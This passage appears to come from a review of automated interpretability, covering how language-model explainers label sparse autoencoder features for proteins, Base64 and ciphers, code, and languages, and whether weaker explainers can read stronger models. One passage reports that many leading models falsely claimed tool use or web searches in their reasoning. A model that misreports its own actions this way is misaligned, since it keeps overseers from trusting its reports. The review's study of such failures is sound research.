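A feature might detect tumour tissue with φ = 0.95 but be labelled "densely packed nuclei". If tumour tissue and such nuclei occur together 90% of the time, the wrong label scores about 0.86. A correct label on a less accurate feature could get the same score. A pathologist would know how to separate tumour from packed nuclei, for instance by testing the feature on healthy lymph nodes, which have densely packed nuclei and no tumour.

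The face images show that this happens in practice. For 14 attributes with known answers, the explainer's labels scored 85.2 on average, and the correct labels scored 88.2. The researchers take the small gap as a sign that the explainer had rediscovered the attributes, and for most of them it had. But its label for "red lipstick" was about dark or black lipstick, and its label for "dark hair" was about natural hair being visible with no head covering. People can spot these errors without training, but they could easily miss equally bad labels on a tissue slide.

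### Knowing a field and finding a pattern in it

Direct comparisons with domain experts are missing, so people often point to how much language models know. Two small studies compared that knowledge with experts' judgement, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. In *Protein Language Model Embeddings Improve Generalization of Implicit Transfer Operators* (2026), an expert judged whether 50 protein domains were suitable for a molecular simulation project. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed with the expert on 47 of them. DeepSeek Chat, from the same company, agreed on only 29, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Since only one expert judged the domains, some of DeepSeek Reasoner's three disagreements may have been the expert's errors.

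*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to feature labelling. A panel of three psychologists judged 723 candidate features of a language model, and the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged the same features separately. After discussion, the psychologists accepted 138. Qwen accepted 286, including 103 of those 138.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen accepted | 103 | 183 |
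| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 |

Qwen accepted about three quarters of the features that the experts considered valid, but the experts had rejected nearly two thirds of the features it accepted. Qwen and the experts agreed on 70% of all features. Rejecting every feature would have produced 81% agreement, so the fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which was 72%. The researchers conclude that the model is a useful assistant, and in their final procedure a psychologist checks its labels.

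Examinations are even less direct evidence of labelling ability. ChemBench tests language models and chemists on written chemistry questions. Exam questions usually name the concept they are about, or at least make clear what kind of answer is needed, so a model that can explain what a carboxylic acid is only has to recall it. An explainer starts from a set of molecule strings with some characters marked, and has to work out whether the pattern concerns acids, oxygen atoms, the length of the string or something else. It may fail to consider the right concept even if it knows it.

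In the Boltz-1 results, Claude could use terms such as "zinc coordination" and "HRD motif" correctly, but it did no better than chance at picking the odd one out when the highlighted letters matched. High examination scores are good evidence that a model knows more names than a general reviewer, but researchers have to give it unlabelled examples to show that it can also find the patterns. Naming what a list of genes has in common is a closer test of this than answering exam questions, particularly if some lists are random and the right answer is that the genes have nothing in common.

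### Features that match no annotation

Most features in the protein studies have no match in a database. Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of their features. *RumiFold* (2026), which studied a language model that predicts how proteins fold, gave 13.7% of features a Swiss-Prot label. To receive a label, a feature had to predict the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Only 1.1% of the untrained dictionary's own features passed this test. The unlabelled features could include undiscovered biology, patterns that biologists know but the database omits, and features with no meaning.

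Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most valuable for discovering unknown concepts, which they define as concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand. Such a concept may be familiar once somebody names it, and an explainer with broad knowledge could be very good at finding it. Labelling a pattern that no biologist has described is a different problem, because neither the explainer nor the expert has a name to retrieve. An explainer that works from annotations may then give the nearest known name, as the database did for the barrel-shaped proteins.

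Gaps in a database are the easiest to identify, because another database may fill them. For example, one protein strongly activated the Nudix feature but had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked it up in InterPro, a database of protein families, and found that it does contain the motif, so the feature was right and the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete. They also used InterPro to confirm a missing annotation for a group of protein-cutting enzymes. In a third case, the feature suggested where bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, by analogy with one annotated relative, but no database could confirm it, and Simon and Zou say the idea needs more work. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses the geometry of proteins instead, which might give names to features that Swiss-Prot's categories miss.

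Ruling out meaningless features is harder. A common method is to train the autoencoder several times from different random starting points and keep only the features that reappear. Jedryszek and Crook tried this with three dictionaries, and it worked well for features that track a single amino acid. But the HRD feature and all four of their zinc features, which were among the most specialised in the set, matched poorly across the dictionaries and fell below the cut-off. A strict filter would have discarded them even though the annotations supported their labels.

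Another approach is to find what a feature helps predict. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained simple linear models to predict protein properties from the features of a larger ESM-2, then examined the features with the most weight. They interpreted these themselves, without an explainer, using a viewer that lines up the sequences and colours the protein's structure. The features that best predicted whether a protein ends up in the cell nucleus included some for nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that direct proteins there. Adams and colleagues point out that if these signals had been unknown, the result would have provided a strong hypothesis about what the sequences do.

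Prediction alone can also mislead. In an early layer of ESM-2, the feature that best predicted helices, a common spiral shape in proteins, actually detects proline, which often sits at the ends of helices. Labelling it "helix" would have been wrong. Adams and colleagues also found a feature that helps to predict whether a protein belongs in a membrane and that is active mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine. They do not know why. It could reflect a quirk of the training data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or a biological mechanism that nobody has described. The pattern in the activating examples is already easy to see, so being better at reading sequences would not show which explanation is right.

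Intervening on the feature gives stronger evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* selects features that seem relevant to an enzyme's activity, then strengthens or removes them while the model generates new sequences. This increased the enzymes' activity as predicted by a computer, which shows that the features affect the generated sequences but doesn't confirm the activity of real enzymes. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, picked out some amino acids that biologists already know to be stabilising and others that nobody had characterised. Experts interpreted the features by hand, and the paper suggests using language models to speed this up. Whether an expert or a language model writes the label, the uncharacterised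 amino acids remain candidates for stabilising the nanobody until somebody changes them in a real one and measures the temperature at which it unfolds.

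## Labels for encodings, code and foreign scripts, checked by program

When a label describes an encoding, code or a script, researchers can write a short program to check which examples fit it. Such a program can decode Base64, find every import statement in a Python file or look up which script a character belongs to, and it applies the same rule to every example. The earliest checks of this kind, from 2023, tested labels that people had written. Explainer models have since labelled similar features in much larger models, but those labels have mostly been judged by other language models.

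### Four features and four programs

Bricken and colleagues wrote programs to check four features of their one-layer model, which respond to DNA sequences, Arabic script, Hebrew and Base64. For a string s, each program estimates

log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

This score compares how likely the string is in the supposed context with how likely it is in the training text as a whole. A positive value counts as a match. For DNA, the context is a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, and for Base64, a random string of the 64 characters. For the two scripts, the programs use Unicode blocks, which are the ranges of character numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to each script.

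The table shows how closely each feature's activity followed its program and how closely the feature matched its nearest equivalent in a second model. The second model had the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

| Feature | Correlation with program | Correlation with second model's feature | Main reason for mismatches with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The program rejects spaces and punctuation within sequences |
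| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first byte of many letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The program also accepts hexadecimal strings |

A low correlation does not mean that the label is wrong. If the feature and the program both gave simple yes-or-no answers, and "yes" was rare, the correlation would be close to

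√(precision × recall)

Precision and recall mean the same here as in the protein studies, with the program in place of the database. A feature active only on Base64, but on just one in seven of the tokens the program accepts, would have a correlation of √(1/7), or about 0.38. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary in strength.

The Base64 program is too broad. It accepts hexadecimal strings because their characters, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, also occur in Base64. The subject model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817, and the two other Base64 features discussed earlier also cover some of the strings the program accepts. The correlation of 0.85 with the second model supports this explanation, since an erratic feature would be unlikely to have such a close match there.

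The DNA program has the opposite fault. It rejects the triplets "TGG AGT" because of the space between them and misses the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where 5' marks one end of a DNA strand. The feature is active on that punctuation, and when the researchers switched the feature off, the subject model became worse at predicting the sequence that followed. In all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues displayed, the feature correctly indicated the presence of DNA, so the plain label "DNA sequences" was more accurate than the program meant to check it.

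The Hebrew mismatch occurs because UTF-8, the usual system for storing text, uses two bytes for each Hebrew or Arabic letter, and the tokenizer often passes these on separately. The bytes below are in hexadecimal.

| Letter | Unicode number | First byte | Second byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew א | U+05D0 | d7 | 90 |
| Hebrew ש | U+05E9 | d7 | a9 |
| Arabic ث | U+062B | d8 | ab |

A second Hebrew feature, A/1/1016, is active on the byte d7 and predicts the byte that completes the letter. If every Hebrew letter were split into two tokens and the main feature were active only on the second, its recall would be 50% and its correlation at most about 0.71, even with a correct label. The Arabic features show a similar split.

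This makes it harder to say who counts as a domain expert. A programmer who cannot read Hebrew is more likely to come up with the label "first byte of a Hebrew letter" than a native reader, who would recognise the script but has no reason to know how UTF-8 stores it.

A check against a table of Unicode blocks can also pass a label that is too narrow. The Arabic-script feature is active on Persian and Urdu as well as Arabic, but the label "Arabic" would pass because the program identifies the script, not the language.

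Most features are harder to check. No simple program could identify text about fantasy games, for example, as Bricken and colleagues point out. For the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, instead of a program, rate how well activating text fitted each label, using about 1,000 activations for each feature they examined. The ratings show whether a feature's concept is present when the feature is active, but Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present.

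### Reading encodings without tools

A decoder can check a label for an encoding feature, but an explainer often has to write the label without one. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested how accurately models could encode and decode 1,700 texts in Base64, from common words to long random keys, without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly right 75.9% of the time, and GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, was exactly right 65.8% of the time. When answers had to be only 95% similar to the correct one, Claude's score rose to 91.6%.

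Memorised fragments probably don't explain all of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it is unlikely to have seen in training. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post about chatbots that answer questions written in Base64, gives a plausible reason. The web contains so much Base64 that a model can predict it more easily by learning the rule than by memorising every string.

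Labelling A/1/1544 doesn't require perfect decoding, only enough to see whether the result is readable. Models from 2025 could probably have done that for many of its examples if they tried to decode them.

Earlier models had more difficulty with letter ciphers. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) told GPT-4o the number of places and asked it to decode short texts without tools.

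| Text decoded by GPT-4o | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The rule is the same for both kinds of text, so GPT-4o must have relied partly on which words were likely. This would be a serious problem for an explainer labelling a feature like A/1/1544, which has to decide whether the hidden content is text at all, because a model that favours likely words could find a message in random data.

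Musawi and Lu also tested whether GPT-4o could state the rule separately from whether it could apply it. In one version of the task, covering both encoding and decoding, GPT-4o first had to write a table of which letter replaces which. Nearly all the tables were usable, and all of those were correct. Yet for English words and a shift of 6, only 10% of the final answers were right. A few lines of code would have applied the tables correctly.

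*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on nine ciphers. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45.14% of the problems. It solved 83% of the problems in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, but only 2% of those in the Vigenère cipher, where a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter. These results are mainly of historical interest because later models improved quickly. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) included deciphering among its text problems, and a late update found that Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the text problems, though some had already been on the web for months.

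The same report also found false claims of tool use or web searches in the reasoning of many leading models that had access to neither. Researchers should therefore look for a record of the decoder's output before believing an explainer's claim that it decoded the examples and found English text.

### When nobody says that the text is encoded

The prompts for the Base64 and Caesar tests named the encoding, and those in *CipherBank* included three solved examples. An explainer usually gets neither, and the marked tokens can fall in the middle of an encoded string. It therefore has to suspect that the text is encoded before it can use any skill at decoding.

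Well-known encodings are fairly easy to guess. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a message in ROT13 without saying that it was encoded. The decoded message asked the model to call the writer Christopher if it understood. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro all replied with the name. In its reasoning, DeepSeek guessed ROT13 from the look of the text, then decoded the message letter by letter. This was an easier case than a set of fragments, because it was a single, complete message in one of the best-known ciphers.

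An unfamiliar cipher is much harder. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) replaced each letter in ten languages according to a random table and presented the result to GPT-5.1 as a new language with an invented name. When asked to translate it with no further help, the model produced unrelated text. In a separate check, models failed even with step-by-step instructions for undoing the cipher. An explainer in this position would probably label the text as an unknown language, missing that it is enciphered. A person would do no better by eye, although a program can break such a cipher from letter frequencies if it has enough text.

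Some explainers may not answer at all. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filter paused Sweigart's chat, and he then switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which did not respond to the request either. Anthropic's guidance warns that Base64, hexadecimal and other encoded data can trigger its filters. *Base64Bench* left out three Claude models because they refused the task or triggered filters too often. In a large labelling run, features for encodings could therefore lack labels more often than other features, even when the explainer knows the encoding.

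### Code features

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for type signatures (the part of a program that states what kind of data a function takes and returns), security vulnerabilities and backdoors. Some of the vulnerability features respond to both insecure code and general discussion of insecurity. A program that scans code for known flaws could check only the part of such a label that describes code. It would count every prose passage as a mistake, even though the feature was behaving as the label described.

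More recent explainer models write very specific labels for code. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries of about a million features on the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B and had GPT-5.5 label a large sample. The labels include "JDBC generated keys" and "ButterKnife Android imports", which most people who do not program in Java would not understand. Other labels describe garbled characters, such as "Ã©" in place of "é", which appear when software reads text with the wrong encoding. A general reviewer might dismiss these characters as noise, but a program could confirm the label by reversing the error.

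One feature is active only on the symbol <= in a binary search, a method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range. GPT-5.5 labelled it "Binary search loop condition". The marked token alone is not enough to identify the pattern, as with the highlighted "the" in mathematical prose.

Qwen3 processes code from left to right, so the feature's activation at <= can't depend on the loop body, which comes later. It can depend only on earlier clues, such as a function called binary_search or variables called low and high. To test this label, researchers could rename the function, or use the same condition to start a loop that reverses a list, and check whether the feature stays active. If renaming the function made the feature inactive, a more accurate label would mention the name.

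Zhuo and colleagues partly checked whether the labels identified the right broad topic. In each layer they studied, Qwen3 sends every token to eight of 128 small sub-networks. The researchers used the activations, without any labels, to work out which sub-networks contributed most to each feature. GPT-5.5 then judged that 86.7% of the labels for one sub-network's features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of a random sample from the others. GPT-5.5 was judging its own labels, but it played no part in grouping the features, so random mistakes in the labels could not have produced such a large difference. This is good evidence that the labels usually identify the right field, but it does not show that a feature labelled "ButterKnife Android imports" is inactive on other Android imports. A simple text search could check that, because an import is a fixed piece of text.

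Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, compared an agent's findings with ones people had made by hand. Their system, InterpAgent, looks for features that respond to a given kind of text and then labels them. They ran it on a small model, trained on Python code, whose individual neurons are unusually easy to interpret. An earlier team had spent about a day identifying four neurons that help the model close quotation marks correctly. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes.

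InterpAgent missed two neurons, one of them because of the categories that researchers supplied. That neuron is active on both single and double quotation marks. InterpAgent was looking for neurons that distinguish among 16 categories of Python code, and single-quoted and double-quoted strings were separate categories, so a neuron that responds to both did not stand out. It missed the other because the earlier team had measured that neuron at a different point in the network. Like labels drawn from a protein database, labels drawn from a fixed list are limited by the categories available.

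InterpAgent then labelled the top neuron for 14 of the categories and tested each label on code written by a language model. The labels predicted the neurons' activity correctly 75% of the time on average. They were always correct for try/except, Python's construction for handling errors, but only 69% correct for class definitions. The low scores could be due to poor labels or poor test code. A parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, could rule out poor test code by finding every class definition in a large collection of real Python.

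### Language features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used InterpAgent on features of Gemma 2 2B that respond to particular languages. In the clearest example, the explainer, GPT-4o mini, had labelled a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, without mentioning the language. InterpAgent tested and revised the label, and concluded that the feature responds to informal French, with technology as a common topic.

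A general reviewer who knew no French would probably not have made that mistake, because they would have noticed first that the text was not English. GPT-4o mini reads both languages easily, which may be why the topic stood out more than the language. People might expect an explainer to make the opposite error, naming the script and missing the meaning.

The error only slightly lowered the label's score on the ordinary detection test. The label that omitted French had an F1 of 0.89, while the revised labels scored 1. Missing one active passage gives that score in a test with five active and five inactive passages, the size Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe. The error was much clearer in another test, where sentences written to fit the original label activated the feature no more than control sentences did.

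But that second test was also unreliable. All four revised labels mention informal French and technology in slightly different words. For the best label, the matching sentences activated the feature 2.53 standard deviations more than the controls did. For another, they activated it 0.72 standard deviations less. Labels this similar should not give opposite results, so much of the variation probably came from the particular sentences the language model wrote.

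The overall results are less impressive than they first appear. For each feature, InterpAgent used seven measures to rank the original label against up to four revisions. The table shows how often the original ranked first.

| Explainer | Features | Original label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
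| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves labels, but these figures do not show that it usually helps. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's original labels came first more often than chance would predict. Revision did clearly rescue the French label.

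InterpAgent's search for language features covered 18 languages in five families, and a language model screened the candidates. The model kept 30 of 753 candidates for the Germanic languages (4%), but only six of 3,394 for Arabic and Hebrew (0.2%). It may have been worse at recognising features for Arabic and Hebrew, or the statistical search may have produced more false candidates for them. A program could help settle this by using Unicode blocks to test whether each of the 3,394 candidates is active on either script. This test would be much less useful for French and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so researchers would need a program that identifies languages.

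All the languages in the study are widely written, so the results do not show how well explainers would label features for small languages. Bafna and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested GPT-5.1 on disguised languages, which keep the grammar of real ones but use words the model had never seen. A dictionary, translated examples and grammar notes improved its translations into English, but only 11.9% avoided the worst possible score, which a translation can get for a single critical error. A rough translation might still reveal that a feature concerns fishing or weddings, but it would not be enough to label a feature for a particular verb ending, where a native reader would have a large advantage.

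Even for a major language, a program that identifies the language of a text may not be enough to check a label. InterpAgent labelled another feature as Spanish or Hispanic language and cultural cues. When the researchers strengthened it, Gemma continued "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica, instead of "Michael" and the University of Iowa. The new sentence was in English, so a program that detects Spanish would have missed the change.

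### Knowledge compared with tools

An explainer's wide knowledge matters less if a person with the right tool can get the same answer. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests models on breaking ciphers, includes an example. FEAL-4 is an old cipher whose well-known weakness is that certain changes to the input produce predictable changes in the output. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 recognised the cipher from its source code and recalled the published attack. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not recall the attack, but they described the cipher to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and Z3 found the key from a few dozen messages. Claude Sonnet 5 also used Z3, although it recalled the attack.

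Recall also had a drawback. *CryptanalysisBench* reports that the Claude models considered a narrower range of ideas, mostly from published work. An explainer could similarly label a feature with a familiar name before checking whether it fits.

Tools can also make up for missing knowledge in labelling. A reviewer who doesn't know how Base64 works can paste a string into a free decoder, and one who has never heard of ButterKnife can look it up in seconds. Researchers can likewise give an explainer a decoder, a Python interpreter and a search engine, and these would have prevented GPT-4o's mistakes with Caesar ciphers. A decoder would not help an explainer that overlooked the pattern, as one did with the tokens ending in "u", but a simple program that lists the letters at the end of each marked token might help.

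Somebody still has to think of using the tools. To avoid depending on that, researchers could run every activating example through a set of common decoders in advance and add any readable result to the prompt. The strings that activate A/1/1544 would then appear next to their decoded text, and both a general reviewer and an explainer would have a good chance of labelling the feature. Decoders occasionally turn random data into something readable, so researchers would also have to run them on inactive examples for comparison.

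Translators are a less complete substitute. A general reviewer with a good translator could probably label a feature for French text about computers as well as an explainer could. But translation loses form while preserving meaning, and many language features concern form. In English, informal French may look like any other casual writing, and the Arabic prefix "al-" becomes an ordinary "the". InterpAgent described one Spanish feature as responding to verb forms that express desire. The translated examples would be sentences about wanting things, which would suggest a label about desire and hide the feature's dependence on Spanish grammar.

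## Weaker explainers reading stronger models

In most of the studies described so far, the explainer was far more capable than the subject model. For example, GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2, and GPT-5.5 labelled features of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Researchers cannot do this for the strongest model, because no stronger model exists to label its features. Weaker explainers are also cheaper. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

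The worry about weaker explainers is that they will give some of a stronger model's features labels that are too broad or wrong, or no label at all. This assumes that the stronger model has features for distinctions the explainer has not learned, and that an explainer can name only distinctions it has learned. Both assumptions are partly true, but the experiments so far test them only indirectly.

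### How a label could fail

A subject model might have a feature for proofs that use the axiom of choice without saying so. This axiom lets a mathematician pick one item from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. For example, suppose the members of each set in an infinite sequence can be put in a numbered list. The usual proof that all the members together can be put in a single numbered list begins by picking a list for every set at once.

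An explainer that knew little mathematics might label this feature "mathematical proofs". The label fits every activating example, but it also fits many proofs on which the feature is inactive. A better-informed explainer might write "proofs about infinite sets". That label would wrongly include Cantor's proof that the real numbers cannot be put in a numbered list, which does not need the axiom of choice, and it would miss proofs in calculus that pick an infinite sequence of points without a rule.

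An explainer that saw nothing in common among the examples would probably still write a label, because the prompt asks for one. The feature would lose that label later, when researchers discarded labels with low scores. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) generated labels for 20,000 features in each of three layers of Qwen3-8B and kept only those with a detection score above 80%, which left about 15,000 per layer. Some of the roughly 5,000 features dropped from each layer may have had a meaning that the explainer did not know.

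### Does a stronger model need a stronger explainer?

Paulo and colleagues give a good reason to believe the first premise. To describe a feature by the inputs that activate it, an explainer has to approximate what the subject model computed up to that point. This may be hard if the subject is highly capable and working on a difficult problem. In the invented example, the explainer would have to follow each proof closely enough to notice a missing rule, which takes skill as well as vocabulary.

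Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output, though. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. But anyone who strengthened the feature and read the output could see what it does without following the computation behind it. This method would help less with a feature for the axiom of choice, because the output might just be more proofs.

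A stronger model may also have many more features without each one being harder to describe. The features for "the" in abstract algebra and "the" in gravitation came from a larger dictionary, and both have short labels that any explainer with a general education in science could write. If most features are like this, explainers need some minimum ability, but that minimum need not rise as fast as the ability of the model being explained.

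Explainers also fail when the subject model is much weaker than they are. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons in GPT-2 that GPT-4 failed to explain, and noticed that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the labels with the best scores. A broad or wrong label is therefore not evidence that the subject is more capable than the explainer.

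The second premise is true of names but less so of descriptions. An explainer that lacked the concept of the axiom of choice could still write "proofs that make infinitely many choices without giving a rule". This label is longer than the name but correct, and a scorer without that concept might apply it more easily. The harder task for the explainer would be detecting the pattern without a familiar concept to suggest it.

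### Early experiments with size

OpenAI's 2023 study varied the size of both the explainer and the subject model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, scores improved slowly as the explainer grew and fell sharply as the subject grew. OpenAI suggested that scores fell because later layers are harder to explain, though the fall would also be expected if weaker models struggle to explain stronger ones.

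Another experiment in the same study gives the best evidence about the cause. The team searched one layer of the subject for directions that were easy to label, instead of labelling its neurons. They started with a random direction, had a label written for it, and adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the activity predicted from the label. They then repeated the labelling and adjustment. The resulting directions averaged 0.718 in simulation scoring, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Both scores came from the same layer of the same subject, so the main cause of the neurons' low score was the neurons themselves, which often mix several meanings.

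This does not show that GPT-4 could have labelled everything in the layer. The search favoured directions that fit labels GPT-4 could write, so it would have missed a direction for a concept GPT-4 had not learned.

Scores also fell with depth inside a single subject model. They fell in the same way when GPT-3 labelled features of BERT, a much weaker model, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain that drop. Later layers may represent more abstract concepts, or mix concepts in ways that short labels do not capture. Lower scores on larger subject models are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to label them.

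Later comparisons used features from sparse autoencoders, which are less likely to have mixed meanings. Paulo and colleagues found that the median detection score was only 0.05 lower with Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Llama was about the same size as the models being explained. But a median is weak evidence about rare specialist features.

Explainers with similar average scores can also disagree about individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues swapped Gemini Flash for GPT-4o mini as the explainer, with the same scorer. The average detection scores were similar, and the intraclass correlations were 0.75 for one subject and 0.85 for the other, so most features kept roughly their old scores. But the two explainers produced substantially different lists of the most interpretable features.

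Training can partly make up for an explainer's small size. Choi and colleagues at Transluce fine-tuned a small explainer whose labels scored higher than a machine-learning researcher's. This training teaches an explainer what a high-scoring label looks like, but is less likely to teach it specialist knowledge such as chemistry.

### Training models to read their own features

An explainer might also learn to read a feature directly, without activating examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does this better for its own features than other models do, using features from Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word and asked what it meant. They trained several explainers on directions paired with Neuronpedia labels, then tested them on 1,550 held-out features.

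GPT-4.1 mini rated how closely each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Li and colleagues also used simulation scoring. They tested the explainers on whole activations too, meaning the subject model's full vector for one token instead of a single feature's direction. The table gives all scores multiplied by 100.

| Source of the label | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
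|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Copy of the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
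| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The 70B model's vectors are twice as long as the subject's, so it needed an extra layer, called a projection, to convert between the two lengths. Li and colleagues started this layer with random numbers in one version, and in the other they first trained it to match the two models' activations on the same text.

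Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals, which lets it explain them better than other models can, even more capable ones. But similar models in the same family share this advantage, since the subject's predecessor and its Instruct version agreed with Neuronpedia just as often. The advantage was greatest when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final agreement score, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own.

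The two versions of the 70B model show that expert knowledge had little to do with these results. They began with the same knowledge and differed in how the projection started, yet the aligned version scored 10 points higher on agreement and nearly three times as high on whole activations. Qwen3-8B learned from more than twice as much text as the subject, in 119 languages, and still did worse. On whole activations, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than both of these trained models, although it had five attempts. The similarity between the explainer's own activations and the subject's mattered most.

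For single features, the 70B model was hardly worse than the subject. With the aligned projection, its labels predicted when the features were active just as well, with a simulation score of 45.2 against the subject's 45.1. Its slightly lower agreement with Neuronpedia may be due more to the reference labels than to the explainer.

Language models wrote those reference labels, and many are poor. The subject model's own labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's in simulation. Li and colleagues inspected 100 labels with an agreement rating of zero. They attributed the zero to the reference label in 43.5% of cases, the rating model in 11%, and the rarity of the feature in 18%. The explainer was plainly wrong in only about 27%. In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic terms, while the trained explainer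 correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

The rating scale could also penalise an explainer for using knowledge that the reference labels lack. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini give a label about jazz musicians and concerts 4 out of 5, or 0.75, when the reference label is about music. If the feature responded only to jazz, the correct label would still get 0.75, while a copy of the vague reference label would get 1.

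None of the explainers was much weaker than the subject, so the study does not test the worry directly. The closest case is Llama 3 8B, which lacks some of its successor's training on longer texts and on languages other than English. It explained its successor's features without any measurable loss. This is encouraging for developers who want to use an older, better-understood model to explain a new one, but the two models' activations are almost identical, and few of the 1,550 features probably depend on what only the newer model learned.

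The explainer most similar to the subject does not always do best. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its Instruct version scored 57.1 on agreement, compared with 43.5 for the subject itself and 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The general abilities from instruction training apparently mattered more here than an exact match between explainer and subject.

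### When the explainer is larger than the subject

*SAEVerbalizer* trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to read their own features in a similar way. With 12,000 training labels, and features from about a quarter to a third of the way through each model, agreement with Neuronpedia was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B model and 48.1% for the 27B model. Agreement rose as the explainer and subject grew together, whereas scores in OpenAI's study fell as the subject grew. However, each model had its own dictionary, so the rise may partly reflect easier features in the larger models.

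Agreement also fell with depth, from 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27B model to 24.5% at layer 53. This may be because a direction inserted at a late layer passes through few further layers before the explainer produces a label. The explainer was a copy of the subject, so the drop does not reflect a difference in knowledge between them.

*SAEVerbalizer* then used the 27B explainer to read the smaller models' features through a projection.

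| Features of | Read by the model itself | Read by the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |

The larger explainer presumably knew far more than either subject, but that knowledge made almost no difference for the 1B model and did not prevent a loss for the 4B model. As in the study by Li and colleagues, access to the subject's own activations seems to have mattered at least as much as knowledge. Using the same method to have the 1B model read the 27B model's features would test the worry much more directly.

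Specialist features would probably have been rare in any case, because *SAEVerbalizer* removed features when a language model found no coherent pattern in their examples. The published examples are mostly ordinary features, such as those for "forever", "lively" and words beginning with "gu".

### Asking questions about activations

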